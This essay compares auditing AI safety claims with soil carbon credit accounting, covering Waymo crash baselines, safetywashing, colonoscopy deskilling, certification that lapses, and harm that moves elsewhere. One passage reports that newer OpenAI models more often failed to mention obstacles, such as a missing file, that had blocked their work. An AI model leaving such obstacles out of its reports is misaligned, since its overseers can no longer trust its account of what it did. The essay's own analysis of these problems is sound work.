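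A robotaxi most directly replaces a taxi or an Uber, so professional drivers are another natural baseline. The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls this simply wrong. The claim is hard to reconcile with Waymo's data, which show about one serious crash per 90 million miles. For the claim to be true, the for-hire fleet's rate would have to be less than about a nineteenth of the human baseline in Waymo's cities. Waymo says it has found no public data on taxi drivers good enough to settle the question.

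The estimate that Waymo prevented 841 injury crashes also depends on each robotaxi mile having replaced a mile of human driving. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, human drivers would have had about 512 injury crashes on the replaced miles. Waymo had 182 across all its miles, so it would have prevented about 330. If fewer than 18% of its miles replaced human driving, it added crashes.

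Waymo replies that it could cause a net increase in injury crashes only by raising total driving by more than 80%, but that arithmetic is wrong. Its cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before they caused as many injury crashes, but if they replaced no human driving, their first injury crash would be a net increase. To calculate how many crashes it has prevented from its crash rate, Waymo needs to find out how its passengers would otherwise have travelled.

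Some people object to judging an AI product by what would have happened without it. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* includes the argument that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The analogy is right about consent, because pedestrians never agreed to take part in Waymo's testing. But drug regulators do consider what would have happened without the drug. They approve a cancer drug because patients who took it did better than a comparison group, and they usually require that patients be assigned to the groups at random.

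### Separating the product from the car around it

A Waymo car does all the driving, but many ordinary cars have only partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays ready to take over. Carmakers usually sell it with simpler crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. Comparing cars with all these features to cars with none would credit partial automation with the safety benefits of the simpler features too.

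In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared Nissan and BMW cars that had both partial automation and crash avoidance with those that had crash avoidance alone. Crash avoidance was associated with fewer crashes and insurance claims, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that partial automation added to the benefit.

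In an invented example, cars without emergency braking or automated driving have 100 claims a year, cars with only emergency braking have 85, and cars with both also have 85. A carmaker could truthfully say that cars with its automated driving package have 15% fewer claims, even though the automated driving contributed nothing. An auditor should therefore compare an AI product with the best version of the same system without it. For an AI scanner at a school, that might mean the same entrance, guards and bag searches with an ordinary metal detector.

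Buyers who pay extra for partial automation may also be different kinds of drivers from those who don't. An auditor can check this by looking at roads where the system doesn't work. If the cars that have it crash less there too, something else about the cars or their owners is responsible. Drivers may also change how they drive because they have the system, and IIHS warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that many trust partial automation too much.

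### When the baseline is the vendor's last model

In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an update had cut undesired answers in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. This is an improvement claim. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to define a good answer, then estimated how often the old and new models fell short. It also tested both models on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. The share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91% in those about suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% in those about conditions such as psychosis and mania.

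The size of an improvement depends heavily on how bad the old model was. On the self-harm test, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction. On the psychosis test, it fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction. The second reduction is larger because the starting rate was much higher, and the final rates are nearly the same. A vendor that was careless at first and then fixed its model could therefore report a bigger safety gain than one that was careful from the start.

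A vendor could let a model get worse for a year, then cut its failures by half and announce progress, while its users were still worse off than two years before. Soil schemes limit the equivalent problem with look-back periods. An AI auditor could likewise require vendors to compare each new model with their best earlier one, and to keep one old version as a fixed reference.

OpenAI reported that clinicians who rated the same answers agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time. That is reasonable for a difficult judgement, but small differences between models could also depend on who did the rating.

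OpenAI's figures, like any claim that a product has improved, don't show whether people in distress do better with ChatGPT than without it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is over a million people a week given its more than 800 million users. If a chatbot's answers are worse than a helpline's, it would harm people who would otherwise have called one, but it could still help people who would have talked to nobody.

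OpenAI could learn more by releasing such updates to users in random order. People who got the update later would be the baseline, and researchers could ask both groups, with their consent, about later crises and whether they had sought help. This would measure the update's effect on people, which is closer to an outcome claim, but it wouldn't compare ChatGPT with no chatbot. Withholding an update that seems safer would be hard to defend for long, but a delay of a few weeks would often be long enough to measure common outcomes, though not suicides.

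### Gains that come with every stronger model

Even a fair comparison between two models doesn't explain why the new one did better. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) examined this question using dozens of language models. They combined each model's results on general tests, such as mathematics and knowledge, into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that best captures how the models differ. They then checked how closely results on various safety tests followed that score.

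Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. More capable models did better on popular tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, so a laboratory could improve its safety results just by building a stronger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress. But capability only weakly predicted how well models resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and more capable models did worse on a test that penalises knowledge useful for making weapons.

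The correlation across models doesn't prove that capability itself caused the better results, because companies with the money to train the strongest models may also spend the most on making them safe. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship may have changed since then.

An auditor could still use the method to build a baseline. Suppose that across the industry, every 10-point rise in capability comes with a 6-point rise on a truthfulness test. A new model gains 20 points in capability and 14 in truthfulness. The trend predicts 12 of those 14 points, which leaves 2 that the vendor's safety work might explain. Subtracting the 12 points is like subtracting the gain that rain caused in a neighbouring field from a soil carbon project's total.

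Whether the 12 points should count as a safety achievement depends on what the claim is for, but there is a good argument that they should. Someone who gets a correct answer about a drug overdose is safer, whichever team at the company deserves the praise. We wouldn't ask Waymo to subtract the crashes it avoided because computer vision improved everywhere. A customer choosing between two models should want the one that does less harm overall, and for that choice each of the 12 points matters as much as each of the other 2.

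The objection is that the gain may not be additional. If it comes with every stronger model, it would have arrived without any safety work, so it isn't evidence that the safety budget was well spent. The gain may also come with new dangers that the test doesn't measure, as the result on weapons knowledge suggests.

The distinction matters most when a vendor uses the gain to justify a risk. A company might argue that its new model is safe enough to release with fewer restrictions because it scores 14 points higher on truthfulness. But the increase in capability that produced 12 of those points may also have made the model more useful to attackers. The company would then be justifying the added danger with a gain that came from the same source, much as a polluter justifies its emissions by buying a credit for carbon that a field would have stored anyway.

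## Does the gain last?

Even if a developer measures a soil carbon gain accurately and subtracts a fair baseline, the carbon can return to the air a few years later because somebody ploughed the field. AI products seldom fail this way, since most of the harm they prevent can't come back. But a claim about an AI product can go out of date within weeks.

### How soil loses carbon

Much of the carbon in soil survives inside small clumps of earth, where microbes can't easily reach it until a plough breaks the clumps open. *Challenges and Opportunities in Soil Carbon Credits* (Kyker-Snowman, Keane and colleagues, 2025), a review for the consultancy Carbon Direct, found that soils lose carbon at widely varying speeds. In some tropical fields, ploughing released about 30% of the carbon in a year's crop residues within four weeks. Other soils, especially fine-textured ones, lost carbon slowly after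 the farmer gave up the new practice.

When farmers ploughed fields long left unploughed, the top 5 centimetres lost 10% to 24% of their carbon and the next 5 lost 3% to 13%. Below 10 centimetres, the carbon held steady or rose, so the total in the top 30 centimetres often changed little. The reversal is less serious because the plough buried much of the carbon instead of releasing it, but some of the original gain may have been only a build-up near the surface.

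Farmers can also lose carbon without doing anything wrong. In a drought, plants grow less and return less carbon to the soil while decay continues. Australia's credited gains faded when rainfall returned to average. *At a Glance* (2026), from the Climate Change Authority, which advises the Australian government on climate policy, also lists fire, flood, disease and land clearing among the causes of reversals on land.

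Developers usually sign farmers up for three to five years at a time and hope they will renew, even when the project has promised to store the carbon for decades. Many farmers rent their land, and if the lease runs out before the carbon contract does, the next tenant may never have agreed to it. A farmer who leaves a scheme and goes back to ploughing can usually keep the money they were paid.

Nobody knows how many farmers go back to their old practices. In a 2022–23 survey, 90% of US farmers who had received payments for cover crops said they would keep planting them. But farmers may not do what they intend, and another study that Kyker-Snowman and colleagues cite found that the area under cover crops and no-till shrank in about 45% of US counties between 2017 and 2022, even though the national total rose. A cautious buyer would assume that all of the carbon gain is lost when a farmer leaves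 the program, which overstates the loss by an unknown amount.

### What a promise of 25, 40 or 100 years covers

Verra requires soil projects to last 40 years. The Integrity Council set the same minimum for projects under the Climate Action Reserve's protocol, though the Reserve itself requires 100 years for a full credit. Australia lets projects choose either 25 or 100 years.

Under Verra and in Australia, these figures apply to the project as a whole, and most credits are protected for less time. According to the Climate Change Authority's *2026 Review of the Carbon Credits (Carbon Farming Initiative) Act 2011* (2026), the obligation to protect the carbon in Australia ends on the same day for every credit in a project. In a 25-year project, a credit issued in the third year has 22 years of protection, and one issued in the 24th year has one year. The averages below assume that credits are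 issued evenly over 25 years in Australia and over 20 years under Verra.

| Commitment | Protection for a first-year credit | Protection for a last-year credit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 25 years | 24 years | A year at most | 12 years |
| Verra, 40 years | 39 years | 20 years | About 30 years |
| Australia, 100 years | 99 years | 75 years | 87 years |

So a company that buys a typical "25-year" credit gets about 12 years of guaranteed storage.

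### Buffers, discounts and tonne-years

A buffer pool is shared insurance, and it works well if the losses are scattered. Suppose 20 projects of equal size each put 5% of their credits into the pool. If a fire destroys all the carbon in one of them, the pool covers the loss. But if a drought takes a tenth of the carbon from all 20, the losses are twice what the pool holds.

The buffer covers losses during the commitment. Australia's permanence discount, a 20% cut in credits for most 25-year projects, allows for losses afterwards. A 25-year project that stores 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide loses 2,000 credits to the discount and 500 to the buffer, and receives 7,500. If a quarter of the carbon later escapes, the remaining 7,500 tonnes still match the credits. If all of it escapes, nothing offsets the 7,500 tonnes that the buyers emitted. The discount is enough only if most landholders keep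 the carbon in the ground after they are free to release it.

Tonne-year accounting avoids that bet by paying only for the time the carbon has been in the soil. The Climate Action Reserve offers it as an option, with 100 years counting as permanent:

$$\text{credits} = \text{tonnes stored} \times \frac{\text{years stored}}{100}$$

Ten tonnes held for ten years earn one credit. The Australian project would earn 2,500 credits, a third of what it gets now, if it held all 10,000 tonnes for 25 years. It could earn more by holding them for longer.

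The weakness of tonne-years is that they treat four tonnes stored for 25 years as equal to one tonne stored for a century. Temporary storage delays some warming, but when the carbon leaves the soil, much of the carbon dioxide that the buyer emitted is still in the air. The buyer could replace each credit as it expires, which Kyker-Snowman and colleagues call horizontal stacking. That only works if the buyer still exists in 25 years and is still willing to pay for its 2026 emissions.

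### Australia's 25-year credits

Australia introduced the 25-year option in 2014, when the government bought most of the credits. Large industrial sites now account for about 80% of demand. The law lowers their emissions limit over time, and they can hand in credits instead of making cuts. Over the past five years, 87% of new storage projects have chosen the 25-year term, led by soil projects. In the two years to mid-2025, industrial sites used 3.8 million credits from 25-year projects, each covering one tonne of emissions. The earliest commitments could end in 2039, and after that nobody has to keep the carbon in the ground.

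In September 2026 the Climate Change Authority called on the government to publish a first assessment of the buffer and the permanence discount by the end of 2027. In 2023 it had recommended regular assessments, and the government had agreed but never carried one out. The Authority also wants the government to decide whether 25-year credits last long enough for industrial sites to use them.

The Authority has raised the option of requiring four 25-year credits in place of one 100-year credit. Under that rule, the 3.8 million credits would have covered only 0.95 million tonnes. The Authority overstates the rule's protection in calling this a very cautious setting that guards against full reversal. Four to one is just the tonne-year ratio. If all the carbon escaped, the buyer would have delayed some warming but would have no stored carbon left to offset its emissions. Since the average 25-year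 credit has only about 12 years of protection, the same logic would require about eight credits instead of four.

The Authority did not recommend a specific change, partly because stricter terms would deter landholders. It also noted that storing carbon now helps slow warming sooner. The Carbon Market Institute welcomed more study of the 25-year option but warned that "perfect permanence settings should not become the enemy of good climate outcomes".

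### A crash avoided stays avoided

Soil carbon is a stock. A credit issued in 2026 is only as good as the carbon that is still in the field in 2050. Most AI safety benefits are flows, which build up year by year. If $b_t$ is the harm that would have occurred in year $t$ without the product, and $h_t$ is the harm that occurred with it, the total benefit over $T$ years is:

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (b_t - h_t)$$

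Nothing that happens in 2027 can change the figures for 2026. If Waymo released a bad software update tomorrow, its cars might start to injure more people than human drivers do, but they would still have prevented the earlier crashes.

Carbon schemes make the same distinction. Australia applies its permanence periods and reversal buffer only to projects that store carbon. A project that destroys landfill methane needs neither, because that methane can't come back. An AI vendor likewise doesn't need a buffer pool for last year's benefits. But some benefits are more like a stock. When an AI tool finds a flaw in a program and an engineer fixes it, the benefit lasts only until somebody rewrites the code and brings the flaw back.

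Customers pay for a claim about how a product will perform next year, and that claim can lapse. A school that signs a four-year contract for a weapons scanner is buying four years of protection based on tests of a past version. For AI products, the permanence question is therefore how long old evidence remains a good guide to the current product.

### When people get worse at working without the tool

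The formula above assumes that the product doesn't affect $b_t$, the harm without the product. That may be wrong if people come to depend on the product and lose skills. Taking the product away would then leave them worse off than if they had never used it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancer.

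*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a wider trial, it was on some days and off on others. The main analysis compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the off days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

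In examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The confidence interval for that 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%. An auditor who compared AI days with off days would have concluded that the software raised detection by 2.9 points. But detection on AI days was 3.1 points lower than it had been before the same doctors ever used the software, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to judge without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI. An auditor can avoid the problem by holding out doctors instead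 of patients, so that some doctors never use the tool.

The study has serious weaknesses. It compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. In particular, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have worked faster, which nobody can check because the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

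Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, a pattern chance alone would tend to produce. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. If the doctors did get worse, they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

Most later work has not found a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

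| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers took it away, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The result for experienced doctors is precise enough to make a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

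Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having help, then recover once the help is gone. Training may matter too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, but it studied only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

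One weak study is enough to justify checking whether AI tools erode their users' skills, though not enough to assume that they do, because even a temporary effect would matter on a day when the software is down. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. A hospital can at least measure how well its doctors work without the tool, once before they first use it and then every year. A soil reversal usually erases only the gain the project was paid for, but a hospital could lose skill its doctors had before it bought the product.

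### What puts a claim out of date

An AI product can change overnight through an update or a new setting, as when Utica turned up its scanners' sensitivity. A product that works for one group of users may not work for a new group, and Waymo's record in five cities would be weak evidence of how it would perform in a city with icy winters. Attackers also adapt, so a safeguard that stops most attempts this year may stop fewer next year.

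An update can also make a model better in one way and worse in another. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

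This update is an improvement for a company that worries about an AI agent overstepping its authority, but it makes the product less reliable for one that depends on the agent to admit when it couldn't finish a job. An overall "safe" rating would hide this difference, so an auditor should decide separately whether each claim remains valid. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the same model could meet a standard in one product and fail it in another.

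### Claims that expire automatically

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", under which audit findings lapse. The certificate would list the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and define which changes are big enough to require a new review. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had checked the new version.

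Different claims would need checking at different intervals. An auditor might look at a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and do a separate review after each major release or serious incident. Software would monitor the model's everyday behaviour continuously. This is more practical than one expiry date for every claim, because a company's incident procedures may stay the same through ten model updates.

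Deciding what counts as a big change is the hard part. Brundage and colleagues admit that experts don't yet agree on this, and that a model's behaviour can shift gradually, without a single event to trigger a review, so a fixed end date is a useful backstop.

Automatic expiry could also discourage vendors from fixing safety flaws. Suppose a vendor finds that its chatbot mishandles some conversations about self-harm. If any update voids its certificate, the vendor may leave the flaw in place until the next scheduled audit. The rules need to let vendors make safety fixes quickly without letting them change whatever they like.

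### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. Manufacturers normally need the agency's permission before making a significant change to a device, which works poorly for software that improves as it learns from new data. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes in it without applying again.

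In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they expect to make and how they will develop and test each one, including the results a new version must achieve before release. They must also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The maker of a colonoscopy tool, for example, might plan to retrain its software on images from a new camera and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the adenomas in a test set. The company can't use the plan to release a version that finds fewer, and it has to go back to the FDA if it wants the software to diagnose a different disease.

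Small changes can still add up. If each new version may be up to 1 point worse than the last, performance could fall by 10 points over ten updates without breaking any rule. A fixed minimum, like the 95% in the example, prevents this. The law has a related safeguard. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one modified later under a plan.

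Change plans suit products with one job and a clear measure of success. A chatbot company would struggle to write a plan for a whole model, because it can't list everything that retraining might affect. It could still write one for a narrower part, such as the filter that detects users in crisis.

### Checking less as evidence builds up

Utah is trying a different approach, loosening human review as the AI builds up a record. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began in October, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions after the AI has made them, and after that doctors check only a weekly sample.

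By the rule of three, if doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients with none, it could be as high as 0.6%. That is probably acceptable for acne cream, but it would be too high for a drug that can kill, so a state that extended the scheme to more dangerous medicines would need to raise the thresholds a lot.

A count of patients is also weak evidence about a product that has changed since the count began. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews would be evidence about software no longer in use. The sensible rule would be to return to stricter review after a major update, perhaps for fewer patients than the first time.

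The weekly sample can catch a gradual decline, and a larger sample is more likely to do so. If the AI's error rate rises to 5%, a doctor who checks 20 prescriptions a week has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. Checking 50 raises that chance to 92%.

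## Is the harm reduced, or moved somewhere else?

A soil project can store carbon that is real, additional and lasting, and still do little for the climate if it causes emissions elsewhere, which is called leakage. AI products can shift harm in a similar way. If a chatbot turns away a user in crisis and the user goes to a worse chatbot, the vendor records one fewer harmful conversation, but nobody is safer.

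### How a farm project moves emissions

Cover crops can reduce the next crop's harvest by taking up water and nitrogen it needs. *Recent cover crop adoption is associated with small maize and soybean yield losses* (Deines, Guan and colleagues, 2022) used satellite data to compare yields on more than 90,000 fields in the US Corn Belt. Where farmers had grown cover crops for at least three years, maize yields were 5.5% lower than on similar fields without them. Soybean yields were 3.5% lower, according to Future Farming's *Why cover crops can lower crop yields*. These losses come to about $40 an acre for maize and $20 for soybeans, on top of roughly $40 an acre for the cover crop itself.

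Other studies have found yield gains. An earlier one, *Satellite detection of cover crops and their effects on crop yield*, noted that farmers tend to plant cover crops on their poorer fields, which makes the practice look worse than it is. After adjusting for lasting differences in soil quality, it found yield gains of 0.65% for maize and 0.35% for soybeans. *Cover crops support the climate change mitigation potential of agroecosystems* cites an 8% gain for maize on conventionally ploughed land and reports that the effect depends heavily on the species planted. Deines and colleagues had no data on species or planting dates, so their figures are averages for cover cropping as farmers currently practise it.

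Besides lost harvests and displaced cattle, manure can cause leakage. A farmer who brings in manure from another farm raises the carbon in their own field, but the field that used to get the manure no longer gets it. Soil samples from the project would show a gain even if the two fields together had gained no carbon.

### How much of the lost crop others replace

When a project takes some output off the market, the price rises. Other farmers respond by producing more, and buyers respond by buying less. A simple formula gives the share of the lost output that other farmers replace:

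$$\text{share replaced} = \frac{e_s}{e_s + |e_d|}$$

Here $e_s$ is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which other farmers raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, $e_d$, is the percentage change in what people buy after the same price rise. It is normally negative, so the formula uses its absolute value.

Suppose the elasticities of supply and demand are 0.5 and −0.3, and soil projects take 1% of a crop off the market. Each 1% rise in price closes 0.8 percentage points of the gap, so the price has to rise by 1.25%. Other farmers then grow 0.625% more, replacing about 63% of the loss, and buyers do without the remaining 0.375%.

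How much of the harm moves elsewhere varies a lot between products. ACR's *Accounting for Leakage* (2023), part of the American Carbon Registry's rules for grazing projects, prescribes elasticities of 0.91 and −0.61 for US beef, and 0.075 and −0.26 for dairy. Under its formula, other producers would replace 60% of lost beef but only 22% of lost milk. ACR then assumes that each replacement tonne causes the same emissions as a tonne from the project farm did before the project. This assumption accounts for methane and fertiliser, but not for the carbon released if somebody clears a forest for pasture.

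### What the protocols deduct

Since October 2025, Verra's *VM0042 Improved Agricultural Land Management* (2025) has required developers to account for lost harvests using a method that Verra first wrote for tree-planting projects, which take land out of farming altogether. In a draft update of that method, Verra's *Module for Estimating Leakage from ARR Activities* (2024), the default assumption is that other farmers replace 75% of the lost output and grow 40% of the replacement on newly cleared land. Verra chose 75% to be cautious, since its analysis of elasticities gave a range of 13% to 72%.

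Multiplied together, the two defaults imply that 30% of any lost output is replaced with crops from new land. If yields there are the same, a 5.5% fall in maize yields leads somebody to clear an area equal to 1.65% of the project. If that land is forest and loses 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, the leakage is about 6 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every hectare in the project. The field in this report's first example gained an extra 0.73 tonnes a year before deductions, so the leakage would cancel more than eight years of gains. If the cleared land is grassland that loses 20 tonnes of carbon per hectare, the leakage cancels less than two years. Verra now lets projects in regions with very little forest use the most common native ecosystem in this calculation instead of forest.

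The Climate Action Reserve deducts far less. Under its *Soil Enrichment Protocol Version 1.1* (2022), the developer compares the project's yields with the regional average, so a drought that hits every farm doesn't count as leakage. The developer then deducts only the part of any relative fall in yield that exceeds 5 percentage points. A maize-only project whose yields fell 5.5% relative to the region would lose 0.5% of its credits. A project with equal areas of maize and soybeans, whose yields fell 5.5% and 3.5%, would have an average fall of 4.5% and lose no credits.

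Even those losses would take time to show, because the Reserve uses the long-term average yield that farmers report for crop insurance. If that average covers ten years, a permanent 5.5% loss lowers it by only about half a percent in the first year.

The Reserve considers the risk of leakage low, partly because a review of 610 studies found that yields tend to recover after a few years. It also expects farmers who lose a lot of their crop to quit the scheme. However, the fields that Deines and colleagues studied had been planted with cover crops for at least three years, which is some evidence against a quick recovery. The argument that farmers will quit is more convincing for a 20% loss than for a 5% loss, which a farmer might accept in return for carbon payments.

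Both protocols stop ranchers from earning credits simply by moving their herds. If grazing falls below its historical average, the Reserve uses the average instead, so the project's accounts still include methane from cattle that have left. Verra makes a similar adjustment unless the developer can show that the animals went to slaughter and that production did not fall.

For imported manure and compost, Verra deducts 12% of the carbon they contain, the share it expects to stay in the soil. A project that imports manure containing 100 tonnes of carbon therefore loses 44 credits. Verra waives the deduction if the developer documents that nobody was using the manure on soil before. The Reserve's leakage rules contain no such deduction.

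Verra's rules also have gaps. The method for lost output counts only the first five years and only land in the same country, so a project loses no credits if American farmers grow less maize and Brazilian farmers clear forest to replace it. Developers may also ignore any source of leakage smaller than 5% of the project's net gain.

### Users who leave for a less guarded product

Age verification laws are good evidence of how people respond when some online services restrict access and others don't. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that led Pornhub and other prominent adult sites to block local visitors. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* tracked individuals' browsing. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 had been on sites that ignored the laws, and those continued as before. Another 30 continued through VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere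 else. About 10 moved from sites that complied to sites that didn't, and only 10 stopped.

An auditor with only the complying sites' records of local visitors would have seen all 50 hours of their browsing disappear and might have called the laws a complete success on those sites. But 40 of those hours (80%) had leaked. These figures cover browsing overall, and children, whom the laws are meant to protect, may have responded differently.

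Search data suggest the same. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* compared states that passed such laws with a weighted mix of states that had not. After three months, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51%, and searches for a site that did not comply had risen by 48%. These are percentages of different totals, so they don't cancel out. Searches for VPNs also rose, according to *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, a summary of the study by CSMaP, the New York University centre whose researchers did it. VPNs are effective because few sites try to stop them. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites and found one that appeared to block VPNs and two that checked ages wherever the visitor seemed to be.

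Bans on online communities have had better results. After Reddit closed several hateful forums in 2015, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that many members stopped using the site and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The researchers could not see what those who left did elsewhere. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that had moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, so fewer people were exposed to them. But members of one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after the move, and some may have become more dangerous.

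When an AI vendor's refusals drive users away, the net effect on harm depends on how many leave and how much worse the alternative is. Suppose a chatbot starts refusing 1,000 requests, 2% of which would have led to harm if answered. The vendor appears to have prevented 20 cases of harm. If 300 of those users turn to a less guarded chatbot that causes harm 5% of the time, 15 cases occur there and the real benefit is 5 cases. If 400 do so, the benefit is zero. A refusal that keeps the user talking, or connects them to a person who can help, may therefore prevent more harm than a flat refusal, even if both score the same on a test of harmful replies.

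### Offenders who choose an easier target

In 1971 Britain began requiring steering locks, but only on new cars. *Crime as Opportunity*, a 1976 Home Office study, reports that new cars fell from 21% of those stolen in London in 1969 to 5% in 1973, while thefts of older cars rose. A carmaker that counted only its new models could have claimed success. West Germany had required locks on all cars, and car theft there fell.

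Protection is less likely to move theft elsewhere when thieves can't see it. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can trace the car if it is stolen. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so they have no reason to pass over a protected car for the one beside it. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) found that car theft fell across whole cities where LoJack was available, and that the owners who bought it received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

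Preventing crime in one place can also reduce it nearby. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits, and it seems to be about as common as displacement. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit, such as locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations included 574 checks for side effects. Crime had shifted in 26% of them, and the benefits had spread in 27%. Where the two amounts could be compared, the crime that moved to nearby areas was usually less than the crime prevented. In 2011 Bowers and colleagues reviewed police operations aimed at small areas and found that crime on nearby streets was more likely to fall than to rise.

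These reviews are a good reason not to assume that all harm moves elsewhere. But most of the studies looked only at nearby streets, so they would miss a burglar who switched to online fraud. A small increase spread over a whole city is also hard to detect. In a much larger experiment, Christopher Blattman and colleagues (2021) worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 high-crime streets to extra policing, better municipal services, both or neither. Property crime appeared to move to nearby streets, and they could rule out a fall in total crime of more than about 2% to 3%. They also found tentative signs that murder and rape fell across the city. Perhaps people who steal for money are more likely to look for another opportunity than people who attack someone in anger.

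If that explanation is right, we should expect AI products that fight fraud and hacking to cause more displacement than the older reviews found. The offenders act for money, and a scammer can try another bank's customers without leaving the house. A weapons scanner at a school might displace fewer attacks, since a student with a grudge wants to hurt a particular person. But the student could still attack that person at the bus stop, and the school's injury count wouldn't include it.

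### Users who feel protected

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. In the 1980s, a Munich taxi company fitted anti-lock brakes to some of its cabs but not to other, otherwise similar cabs. The psychologists Karl Aschenbrenner and Bernhard Biehl found that the cabs with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents. Observers who rode along without telling the drivers their purpose saw sharper cornering and less careful lane-keeping in those cabs.

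Risk compensation doesn't always appear. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat-belt laws in US states saved lives. They found no significant sign that the laws endangered pedestrians by making drivers careless, an effect economists had long suspected. Risk compensation seems more likely when people can feel the protection working, as they can with brakes, and when taking the risk gets them something, such as a faster trip.

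AI tools often meet both conditions. Neil Perry and colleagues (2023) asked 47 people to solve security-related programming problems, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The study is weak evidence about today's tools because it used an early assistant, and current models write much better code. But the overconfidence could persist, because people have less reason to check a tool that is usually right. Safety researchers have the same worry about drivers who use partial automation.

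A school could become less careful in the same way. In Utica, tip-offs led staff to knives that the scanners had missed. If students stop reporting because they trust the scanner, the school loses some of the protection it had before, and an auditor who tested only the scanner would not detect that loss.

### Good for each user, bad for the group

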